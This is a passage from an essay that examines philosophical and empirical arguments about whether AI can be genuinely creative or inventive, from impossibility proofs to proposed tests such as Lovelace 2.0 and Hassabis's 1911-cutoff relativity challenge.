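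Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026), in *ALPS*, built a test on which only work that is both original and correct counts. Each task gives an equation similar to x·y = y·x but more complicated. The solver must construct an infinite mathematical structure that obeys the equation, or prove that none exists. A computer checks the answer, and a generator can produce new tasks without limit, so no model can have seen them in training. Eight configurations of leading automated provers, which are not language models, together solved 2.2% of 4,141 tasks, and twenty times as much computing added only 0.6%. But a language model that solved even one would have produced something fully valid and new, which the formula rules out.

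Cropley's other claim, that language models can't rise above the average human, is empirical. It fits badly with *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025), which found that nearly all of 35 models outscored 75 people at connecting unrelated things. A more plausible limit on current methods comes from *CreativeBench* (2026), which reports that larger models get better at combining ideas but not at exploring. It suggests that exploring needs stronger search or reasoning, not simply more data. If so, a change of method could remove the limit.

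### Beliefs that defy the data

Even without Cropley's formula, one could still argue that a model trained on the past can only repeat it. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) develop this argument by claiming that a system that learns from data holds each belief about as strongly as past data support it. But new knowledge often starts with a belief that the available data count against. People who hold such a belief can work out what would have to be true for it to be right, then do experiments to produce the missing data. Felin and Holweg conclude that a system that only predicts from past data has no reason to begin such experiments, so it can't generate new knowledge except by random fluke.

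Their main example is human flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's attempt failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel, tested wings of many shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

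Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written by then. Asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would call him deluded, because in most of its texts the Earth stands still. They add that it would be more likely to endorse astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended.

A model that only repeated the majority view in its books would indeed have sided against Galileo. But a model that learned by predicting the positions of the planets, rather than the next word of a book, could have come to side with him. By 1633 the most accurate tables were Johannes Kepler's, which put the Sun at the centre. In November 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi had watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun, as Kepler had predicted.

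The evidence against flight was also weaker than LeConte supposed. His 50-pound limit was for animals that fly with muscles, and an engine can deliver more power for its weight than muscle can. The Wright brothers studied birds too, but they looked at how birds position their wings in a turn. They seem to have understood the data better than Kelvin did, rather than defied it.

People can also test an idea without believing in it. Suppose an experiment costs 1,000 dollars and has a 1% chance of leading to a flying machine worth a million dollars. The expected gain is 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 dollars. Someone who thinks flight is very unlikely still has a good reason to do the experiment, so a machine whose beliefs match its data exactly could pursue unpopular ideas too.

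Inventors of perpetual motion machines also believe in something despite the evidence. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case where the stubborn belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions. The Wright brothers differed from the perpetual motion inventors in how well they tested their ideas. Machines can also run tests, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is doing a small experiment too. Felin and Holweg say that language models cannot use experiments to find out what is true, which is reasonable for a model that only produces text, but not for an agent with tools.

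They also state flatly that language models don't reason. They say a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 exposes the weakness of present systems. The puzzles were designed so that memorised answers would not help. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version, so the original puzzles no longer support the claim that such models don't reason.

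Felin and Holweg extend their argument to theories that the brain works by predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. If one of those theories is true, their argument implies that people can't originate anything either, but they think the theories are wrong about people. In a footnote, they link people's ability to theorise to their being biological organisms, but say they have no room to explain how. In another footnote, they allow that future AI systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they describe. So their argument is about a way of using data, and they don't claim it rules out all machines.

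One part of their case still holds for agents that experiment rather than only predict. They consider formulating a problem a higher form of intelligence than solving it, and the Wright brothers' most inventive step may have been to see that flight was really three problems. A machine that runs good experiments may still depend on someone else to choose the problems it investigates.

### Is it intractable to learn to behave like a person?

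In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, whatever method the machine uses to learn. Intractable means, roughly, that the computing time grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. For instance, if the time doubles with every added bit, a problem of 300 bits takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

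Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the theorem and then attacks it. The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample examples of situations together with what people did in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

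Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of acceptable behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all behaviours. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose n is 100, d is 2, and ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are acceptable. A program that acts at random succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's has to succeed 1.01% of the time. The theorem sounds very strong because this requirement sounds so small.

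The proof shows that a method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, the solver receives example strings of bits, each labelled yes or no, and a guarantee that either some short program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. If Ingenia had a reliable learning method, she could run it on the examples and try the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, she would know that the labels had a pattern. Since nobody can solve that problem efficiently, van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists.

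Guerzhoy objects that the proof requires the method to work on any examples that a computer can efficiently generate. These include labels from a cryptographic function, which engineers design so that nobody can find the pattern. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, nearly all the moves people make in chess are legal. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Similarly, sudoku is believed to be intractable on grids of unlimited size, but people routinely solve the 9-by-9 puzzles in newspapers.

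Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about people. One could replace human behaviour with the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection and prove in the same way that no computer can learn to label them, but computers have done this well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

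Language models make it even harder to see how the theorem is relevant. If the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word, a random guess from 100,000 words will be right once in 100,000 tries, and language models do vastly better. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as situations grow without limit. But people only face situations of ordinary size, and for those the theorem doesn't rule out any particular machine.

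Guerzhoy says that someone repairing the proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. They would also have to show that no learning method has built-in biases that happen to suit that behaviour, as those of certain networks suit photographs. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning from data will succeed.

If someone did repair the theorem, it might rule out evolution, which also arrived at human behaviour by trial and error in a limited time. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described natural selection mathematically as a restricted kind of learning from examples, so that a learning algorithm can find anything that natural selection can find efficiently. A defender of the theorem could answer that evolution never had to match a given pattern of behaviour. It only had to produce creatures that survived, and human behaviour was the result. This is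 a good answer, but an engineer who wants an inventive machine doesn't have to match human behaviour either. AlphaZero plays chess better than people do, and would play worse if it imitated them. So even a repaired theorem would limit only machines whose goal is to imitate people, whatever learning method they used.

### Uses that nobody can list

The biological argument that Felin and Holweg left to a footnote appears in a paper they cite there, *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman. It concerns affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a goal. In Kauffman's favourite example, a screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The argument runs roughly as follows:

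1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a screwdriver in advance. There is no definite number of them, they have no natural order, and one can't deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can handle only possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
4. Therefore algorithms can't find new uses, although organisms can.

The second premise is plausible, but it is true of people as well. Nobody has ever had a complete list of the uses of a screwdriver, yet people have still found new ones, such as spearing a fish. Similarly, no program can list every truth about whole numbers, but a program can go on proving new ones forever.

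The third premise is ambiguous. In one sense, it is easy to define every describable use in advance. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, texts of 1,000 characters. Given enough time, a very short program would print them all, including any use a person could describe in that length. The list would be useless by itself because nearly all of it would be gibberish. The hard part is recognising the few texts that describe something worth doing, which a machine can sometimes do with a simulation or a physical test.

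Roli and his colleagues could reply that a string of characters isn't a use until it matters to someone. A fish spear is useful to a hungry person, and a computer doesn't get hungry. They hold that organisms have goals of their own because they have to keep themselves alive. But the argument then depends on goals, and the point about lists no longer supports it. A machine that looks for ways to open a tin because its owner wants it open can still find a way that nobody has thought of.

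Evolution finds new uses too. Many palaeontologists think that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped their descendants to fly. Natural selection works without foresight or a list of possible uses. If variation and selection were enough to find this new use for feathers, a computer that varies and selects might find new uses as well. Roli and his colleagues deny that they were enough, arguing that evolution can be truly open-ended only because organisms are agents. Their case against AI depends on this controversial claim about biology.

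Whether a computer could in principle simulate a brain is a question of physics. If it could, it could simulate someone discovering a new use for a screwdriver, and an algorithm would then have done what the argument rules out. The argument therefore requires that organisms do something no algorithm can reproduce, and the difficulty of listing uses is no evidence that they do. The conclusion also applies only to AI that consists of writing and running algorithms. It doesn't exclude an artificial organism that builds and maintains itself, which would be a much greater change of method than a new kind of language model.

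### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025). They argue that to build a machine as intelligent as a person, engineers would have to emulate the human mind in software, which would require a mathematical model of it. But a mind, they say, is a complex system that constantly exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings, responds differently in different contexts and develops new kinds of behaviour. In their view, mathematics can describe such systems only in part or for a short time, so no one can model a mind well enough to build the machine. They expect computers to go on doing well at narrow tasks.

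They are probably right that nobody will write down equations that predict what a given person will say next year. But predicting one complex system is different from making another of the same general kind. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a particular day six months from now, but their computers can simulate six months of realistic weather, with storms and fronts that behave like real ones. Likewise, an inventive machine would have to produce good inventions, not the same ones a particular inventor would have produced.

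People have often made things that they couldn't model. Farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Developers of language models write the training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that no one chose. The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, published a few months before ChatGPT, argued that machines would not master human language. Language models have since become fluent, though Landgrebe and Smith may still deny that this amounts to mastery. That fluency did not require the kind of model they had in mind, a model of a speaker's brain.

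Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model. It works reliably only while the world resembles its training data, and human affairs keep changing. This is a weakness of present systems. But people also learn from the past, and they cope with change by learning more. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to show that a machine can't do the same. The complexity of the brain doesn't show that, because a brain learns without containing a complete model of itself or of its society.

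The argument would have the most force where an invention's value depends on how people will respond to it, as with a novel, a political movement or a new kind of business. A designer can't calculate those responses in advance, so she has to try things. The argument has hardly any force in mathematics, where the rules stay fixed and a valid proof stays valid. AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying matrices without a model of Volker Strassen's brain. If engineers can never completely model a mind, whatever method they use, they may be unable to copy a particular mathematician, but they can still build a machine that proves theorems she could not.

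## Does creativity require experience, a body or aims of one's own?

Someone can accept that no proof limits what machines can make and still deny that machines are creative. On this view, creativity also depends on who or what did the work, and how, so a machine could match every poem, theorem and invention that people have produced without being creative. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what the machine would lack, and have suggested intentions, curiosity, a place in a human community, and a living body.

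### Three identical drawings

Three identical drawings of a heron could appear on a beach in different ways. A woman could scratch one into the sand with a stick. A robot arm could draw another, guided by an image model that someone had asked for a heron in a few strokes. The wind could make the third. Anyone who judges creativity only by the product has to rate all three equally.

If someone then asks for a heron taking off, the woman can draw one, and the model probably can too, but the wind will almost certainly never produce another heron. So the wind lacks an ability that the others have, even though its drawing is just as good. The woman, unlike the model, has watched herons, chose to draw one, and may be proud of the result. If the model still does as well as she does with every later request, and is as good at thinking of things to draw unprompted, her experience and pride affect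 how we describe what she did and whether we praise her for it, but they don't give her any ability that the model lacks. If the model does worse, her experience and pride may give her such an ability.

The claim that creativity requires experience can mean two things. It can mean that experience is part of the definition of creativity, as being unmarried is part of the definition of "bachelor", or that a lack of experience makes the work worse. We can test only the second claim by judging the work. If experience is part of the definition, no drawing, however good, could show that a machine without experience is creative. The claims that creativity requires a body or aims of one's own are ambiguous in the same way.

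### Agency and praise

Gaut, who gave the example of the accidentally spilled paints, is the best-known defender of the view that creativity is a form of agency. He argues that oysters that make beautiful pearls and trees that grow elegant canopies are not creative, because they have no beliefs or desires and so do not act at all. According to a University of British Columbia summary of his view, creative acts are intentional and guided by know-how. Understanding and evaluation matter too. Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher of art, described an artist as someone who accepts or rejects each new idea after seeing how it relates to what she has already adopted.

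A model's drawing is not an accident, but that doesn't make it intentional. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard points out that her houseplants grow towards the window neither by accident nor intentionally.

Pearson and colleagues report two more arguments from Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes. First, "This sunset is creative" seems to be nonsense, because no agent made the sunset. Second, calling someone creative is praise, and praise makes sense only for those who are responsible for what they do.

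Pearson and colleagues reply that these arguments rest on intuitions about how people use the word, and that usage is changing. They found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in English-language books since about 2017, though they admit that the count includes sentences denying that it exists. They also cite a 2022 survey in which people rated artificial agents lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. This fits the idea that agency is part of the ordinary concept of creativity, but it doesn't show that people judge agency first.

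How people use the word "creative" is evidence of what the word means. If everyone began to call sunsets creative, the sunsets themselves would not change. The argument from praise has the same limit, because whether a machine deserves praise for a bridge design doesn't affect whether the bridge will stand.

### Curiosity

Brainard thinks that creativity requires curiosity as well as agency. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a library book step by step. The other starts with a vague idea, tries things and makes changes as she goes, partly because she wants to see what she can build. Only the second is creative, and Brainard explains this with Gaut's principle that a creative person can't know in advance precisely both what she will make and how she will make it. Since she has to find out, Brainard concludes that creativity involves a motivation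 to gain knowledge or understanding. She also defends a general account of creativity as a kind of successful exploration that only agents can achieve.

To see whether a language model qualifies, Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese. The result was funny and full of admiration for cheese, but it would be silly to conclude that ChatGPT likes cheese. She compares this to a suggestion by the philosopher Susan Wolf about the painter El Greco. If an eye defect had prevented him from seeing his strangely elongated figures as we do, Wolf thinks, it would be a mistake to judge him by what we see in them. Brainard adds that ChatGPT doesn't look for anything until someone tells it to, and that what it learns doesn't matter to it.

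She concludes that AI "can create, but it cannot be creative". She limits this claim to the language models that were public in the summer of 2023, and to the rich sense of creativity that people value in one another. She accepts that brains and computers obey the same physics, and doesn't rule out a future machine that is creative in this sense.

Some of her evidence is also out of date. She cites researchers who found that GPT-4 had nowhere to work through intermediate steps and didn't go back over its answers unless a user prompted it. Current agents write out their reasoning, test their work and revise it. She also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, which is weak evidence because developers train such systems in how to talk about themselves. Her point that nothing matters to the model doesn't depend on either piece of evidence, since an agent might search for a proof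 for a week without caring whether it finds one.

But it is less clear that caring would help. In reinforcement learning, engineers can reward a system for exploring. One common method adds a bonus for entering a situation the system has met *n* times, counting the present visit:

total reward = reward for the task + *β* / √*n*

Here *β* sets the size of the bonus for exploring. If *β* is 1, the first visit earns a bonus of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so the system learns to try things it hasn't tried before. Franceschelli and Musolesi call such methods an approximate, synthetic version of real motivation, which would include finding a task interesting in itself and even reframing it to make it more enjoyable. An exploration bonus may give a system the same benefit the second carpenter got if her dollhouse is better because she tried more things, but a bonus for unfamiliarity won't be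 enough if it is better because she noticed which of her experiments were worth pursuing. Engineers can investigate this question about ability without deciding whether anything matters to the machine.

### Changing a community's standards

The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly thinks the obstacle is social. In *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), he argues that an innovation counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good. His main example is Arnold Schoenberg, who arranged the twelve notes of the scale so that none of them dominates. A riot broke out at a concert Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913. His techniques later spread to film scores and jazz, and Kelly says Schoenberg changed what people understand music to be.

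Kelly accepts that a program could rewrite its own rules and produce music as strange as Schoenberg's. But he thinks people accepted Schoenberg's music because they could hear in it a vision of what the world should be. He argues that an algorithm is not a moral agent, so we would be wrong to interpret its output as a vision of anything. A machine might therefore write better music in Bach's style than Bach did, because a standard for that already exists, but it couldn't change the standard.

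Kelly is mostly claiming that people would be mistaken to take new standards from machines, rather than predicting that they never will. He says his claim is "not absolute", because people might come to see machines as vastly superior and call them creative, but he thinks they would be denigrating themselves by doing so. So even if every living composer adopted a style that a machine had invented, he could still deny that the machine was creative. But the composers would be writing a new kind of music, and the machine would have had the influence that Kelly says makes an artist great.

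People can also learn to value something that expresses no vision. Japanese potters came to prize the ash that happens to melt onto pots in a wood-fired kiln. Kelly could answer that the vision came from the potters, not the kiln. That seems right, and listeners might likewise supply the vision for a machine's music. They would then deserve some of the credit, but the music would still have come from the machine.

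Kelly also argues that a machine can never massively surpass us in mathematical creativity. Suppose a machine announces a proof of a famous conjecture. If experts can understand it, he grants that the machine might count as a creative mathematician, but says it hasn't massively surpassed us. If they can't, he says it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone.

The first half of the dilemma fails because understanding a proof is different from finding it. A machine that settled a famous conjecture every day would have massively surpassed the specialists, even if they could quickly follow every proof. The second half is stronger. If only a program such as Lean can follow a proof, mathematicians learn that the theorem is true but little about why, and Kelly is right that they want reasons. Still, knowing that the theorem is true would be valuable to a cryptographer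 whose system is secure only if it is.

### A living body

Some philosophers also argue that AI's lack of a body limits its creativity. Zappulli's *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* draws on the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text that took shape before 221 BCE. In one of its stories, a man called Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. He tries to make it into a water container, but can't lift it. He then splits it to make a ladle, which is too big to scoop into anything, so he destroys it. Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

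Zappulli argues that Huizi considered only the uses for gourds that his culture had taught him and couldn't see the gourd in any other way. The *Zhuangzi* describes the world both as having a structure of its own and as a "big clump" that one can carve up in different ways. We can therefore represent reality in more than one way, much as people see different things in the same inkblot. On this account, creativity begins in perception, before anyone combines ideas, and Zappulli holds that it requires a living body that interacts with the world. The artist Donnarumma (2025), in *AI and Corporeal Knowledge*, similarly holds that making art and being a body are inseparable.

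The story supports the claim that new ways of seeing matter, but it doesn't show that only living things can have them. AlphaZero has no body, yet it found its own way of representing chess positions. A body surely supplies useful information, such as how heavy a wet gourd is, but a robot that isn't alive can also weigh a gourd and see whether it floats.

Someone could test this by giving unfamiliar objects to people, language models and robots, and comparing the uses they find. The gourd wouldn't be a fair test, since the *Zhuangzi* is probably in a language model's training data.

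The text can also be read in other ways. In *Creativity and Yóu* (2022), Julianne Chung finds in it a view of creativity centred on spontaneity and "wandering". According to Brainard, creativity in Chung's interpretation doesn't have to produce anything new.

### Creativity without conscious aims

The philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner argue that evolution is creative although it has no aims, partly because evolving populations respond to obstacles. Gaut would deny that evolution is creative, since it has no beliefs or desires. But evolution produced wings and eyes. If it did so without creativity in Gaut's sense, a machine might also be able to produce remarkable new things without it.

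In reply, Boden treats much of the human mind as a mechanism with processes like a computer's, so we can ask whether a machine carries out the same operations, such as combining ideas. She and another philosopher, Peter Langland-Hassan, also point out that artists often work without a clear idea of what they are making and can't explain afterwards how they did it. If creativity required a conscious plan, much great art would not count as creative. Someone who thinks creativity requires agency could instead require only that the artist intend to make something and judge the result. But an AI agent that writes ten melodies and keeps the best one does something similar, and excluding it would mean requiring that the intention and judgment be conscious.

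Psychologists who study animals count it as a sign of insight if an animal works out a solution in its head before acting. In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher of science Marta Halina argues that AlphaGo's search through possible continuations of a game is a form of this, although AlphaGo can do it only in Go, while creative problem-solving in animals is more general. By her standard, which concerns what a process does, AlphaGo has one part of creative problem-solving and lacks another.

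Langland-Hassan compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord to explain how work can be neither intended nor accidental. When someone strums the guitar, the harmony isn't an accident, even though the guitar has no intentions. Pearson and colleagues think this account is too weak, because a machine that made one good painting and then broke down, or made the same painting forever, could also be "tuned". They propose that creativity is an ability to repeatedly produce new and valuable things in a way that isn't random. Stated intentions are good evidence of this ability, but so are repeated success, adjustment to obstacles, and knowledge that someone designed the system for the purpose. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but the planning and the many smaller inventions in *Wuthering Heights* show that she could have written another.

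This account handles the three drawings well. It counts the woman as creative but not the wind, and it counts the model if the model can keep producing good new drawings. It also explains why intention seemed essential, since a person's plans are often our best evidence that she didn't just get lucky. It gives a usable concept to anyone who doesn't reserve "creative" for conscious beings, though it doesn't refute those who do.

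### Ten requirements

Zeng's test for a creative machine has ten requirements. The machine must find faults, intervene and learn from the consequences. It must represent the environment in which its work matters, and limit its attention to part of that environment. It must also be able to redraw the boundaries of the problem and build large structures out of small local steps. Finally, it must take account of values and support human life and agency.

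Systems can meet these requirements to different degrees. Zeng says current agents are strong at generation and tool use, and have partial perception through search, memory and feedback from tools. Automated research systems also form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their results. But people usually define the problem for these systems and often have to redefine its scope. The systems understand their environment and the values at stake only incompletely, and an agent may revise an answer without learning anything lasting from the mistake. Zeng leaves the question of how to measure these requirements to later work.

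Most of the requirements on the list are abilities, so experiments can help show whether an AI has them. For example, researchers could give an agent a failing factory and no instructions, and see whether it finds the fault. An engineer who invents an ingenious weapon and cares nothing for its victims would fail the last two requirements. She would be a bad person but still creative, so those two requirements better describe the machines we should want than what creativity requires.

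### Does a lack of experience make the work worse?

Franceschelli and Musolesi say that interest in a task improves the work, citing a 1985 study of creative writers by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. They also say that people are more creative when they solve problems they found themselves. These findings are about people and may not apply to machines. Boredom may lead a writer to settle for the first adequate idea, but a machine that never gets bored may keep searching for as long as its program runs.

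Researchers can test whether a machine does better creative work when it keeps what it learns, has a camera and an arm, or chooses its own problems, by comparing two systems that differ only in that respect. They can't do this with conscious experience, because nobody knows how to add it to a machine or remove it, so the evidence has to be indirect. If a machine without experience equals the best human work in some field, experience isn't necessary for work of that quality in that field. If machines fall short, a lack of experience is only one possible explanation, alongside poor memory, poor data and too little search. Langland-Hassan asks how we know that present systems aren't conscious. If a successful machine might be conscious, its success doesn't tell us whether experience was needed.

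A work could be less valuable because its author lacks experience, even if every word stayed the same. In his Nobel lecture, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro described stories as one person telling another how life feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. Brainard argues that a machine that shares no experiences with us can't offer this, however well it writes. A letter from a friend in prison loses most of its value if a program wrote it, even if every sentence is beautiful. Some readers want novels and songs to be partly like that letter, and for them better prose can't make up for what a machine's novel lacks. But a proof is just as valid, and a vaccine works just as well, whoever or whatever produced it.

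## What would count as evidence that machines can or cannot match human inventiveness?

People can test what a machine makes without settling whether it has experiences. But a machine can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with inventiveness, so they need to know what each test measures.

### Output that the makers can't explain

Turing's imitation game encourages programmers to build tricks that fool the judges, according to Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They proposed a different test, named after Ada Lovelace. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates it, an artificial agent passes if and only if

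- it produces an output,
- the output results from a process that the agent can repeat, not from a hardware error, and
- its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the agent produced the output.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* treats a program's result as evidence of inventiveness only if the programmer can't explain it afterwards. Surprise isn't enough, because programs often do things that nobody anticipated. Turing's machines surprised him when he forgot his own assumptions, but he could explain what had happened, so they would have failed this test.

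The difficulty lies in the word "explain". Suppose a language model writes a striking line of verse. Its developers can store every number in the network and repeat every multiplication that led to the line. If this counts as an explanation, no digital computer can pass. Riedl reports a similar criticism, that no agent can pass the test because anyone able to build it could explain its output, given enough time.

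If an explanation must instead be understandable to a person, such as why the model produced this image and not another, the developers often can't give one. Large neural networks then pass the test far too easily. Because the test doesn't require the output to be good, even a network that mistakes a husky for a wolf passes if nobody can work out why.

On this reading, the test mostly measures how little the designers understand about their model. If researchers learned next year how to trace a line of verse back to its causes in the network, the model would fail the test while writing the same poems. Likewise, a composer wouldn't become less creative if neuroscientists found out how she composes.

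### Stories to order

Riedl's version, Lovelace 2.0, drops the requirement about explanation. An evaluator chooses a type of work and sets conditions for it. In his example, the agent must write a story in which a boy loves a girl, aliens abduct him, and she teams up with a talking cat to save the world. The agent passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets every condition. A referee who knows the art form can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

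To compare agents, each evaluator begins with one condition and adds another in each round until the agent fails. If the first failure comes in round *n*ᵢ for evaluator *i*, and there are *m* evaluators, then

score = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ) / *m*

If an agent tested by three evaluators first fails in rounds 4, 6 and 11, its score is the average, 7. Riedl calls this the average number of challenges passed, but the agent passed 3, 5 and 10 challenges, an average of 6.

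The test's conditions make it hard to pass by copying a finished story from the Web. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass, whereas current language models can write the talking-cat story in seconds. But he deliberately ignores beauty and requires only what an unskilled amateur could do, so a story is judged on whether it meets conditions such as including the cat, regardless of its quality. Passing is therefore good evidence that a system can combine ideas on request, but hardly any evidence that its ideas are new to history. The test also has no pass mark, and the survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that it takes a lot of human labour.

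### Judging without knowing the author

Expert ratings measure quality better than a list of conditions does, and hiding the author's identity keeps the experts' opinions of AI out of their ratings. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) covers both whether people can recognise AI art and whether they esteem it. The two can differ, since judges may spot a machine's poems every time and still prefer them, or fail to tell them from human poems because both are equally forgettable.

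How organisers choose the works can decide the result. Suppose a machine and a poet write equally well on average, with equal variation. If the organisers enter the best of ten machine poems against a single poem by the poet, the machine wins 10 times out of 11, because any of the eleven poems is equally likely to be the best. A fair comparison would allow both sides the same selection, or report that a person did the selecting.

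Blind judges can miss a borrowing from a poem they haven't read, so someone has to search for sources separately. A short extract can't show whether a writer can keep a whole novel coherent. Blind judgement is least reliable for the most original work, because experts may take decades to see its value, as Semmelweis's colleagues did with hand-washing.

### Could a machine have found general relativity?

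Demis Hassabis proposed a much harder test at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The News' *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as suggesting "training an AI system with a knowledge cut off at 1911" and then seeing whether it could reach general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would call a system that succeeded artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. He added that current systems don't generate new hypotheses of this calibre, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026).

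The strength of the evidence depends heavily on what the machine may read. In 1907, Einstein had the central idea of general relativity, that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. In 1911, he published a prediction that starlight bends near the Sun, though by only half the correct amount. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model that read everything up to the end of 1911 would therefore be finishing work that Einstein had already begun.

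In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't come up with the starting assumptions of a new theory. Zahavy distinguishes abduction, which proposes an explanation, from deduction, which draws consequences from rules, and induction, which infers rules from many examples. On this account, Einstein had too few observations to reach his axioms by induction, and he couldn't deduce them because deductions start from axioms, so he must have made a leap of abduction. According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, and that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.

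Zahavy's argument shows that Einstein didn't find the theory by fitting a curve to measurements. It is less convincing about language models, which can write down thousands of possible assumptions and work out what follows from each. They might never write down the right ones, but the experiment would test that. Zahavy expects that models with a consistent picture of the physical world could help machines arrive at the right assumptions, so his claim is about present methods.

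A machine could also do brilliant work and still fail the test. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity. It turned out to be wrong, since it implies that the Sun doesn't bend starlight. A machine that invented Nordström's theory from the same books would have outdone nearly every physicist of the time but still failed. Elon Musk made a related objection, that the test describes superintelligence rather than general human intelligence because Einstein was so exceptional (NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Passing would be very strong evidence of inventiveness, but failing wouldn't show that a machine is less inventive than most people, since almost everyone would fail too.

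### Models trained only on old texts

The easiest way to run the experiment would be to tell a modern model to assume that it never learned anything after a certain year, as in a prompt reproduced in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026). But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model told that it is 1928 may avoid mentioning the crash of 1929 but still advise against buying shares.

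Researchers have therefore trained new models only on old texts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes such models for Polish and lists several others. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and comes in versions whose training data stop at different dates between 1913 and 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running Hassabis's test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a *Nature* report, describes the results. Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of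 metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and it mostly failed, often imitating the language of old physics without working out how the phenomena were related.

Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. This was a large hint, so a success would have been less impressive than it sounded.

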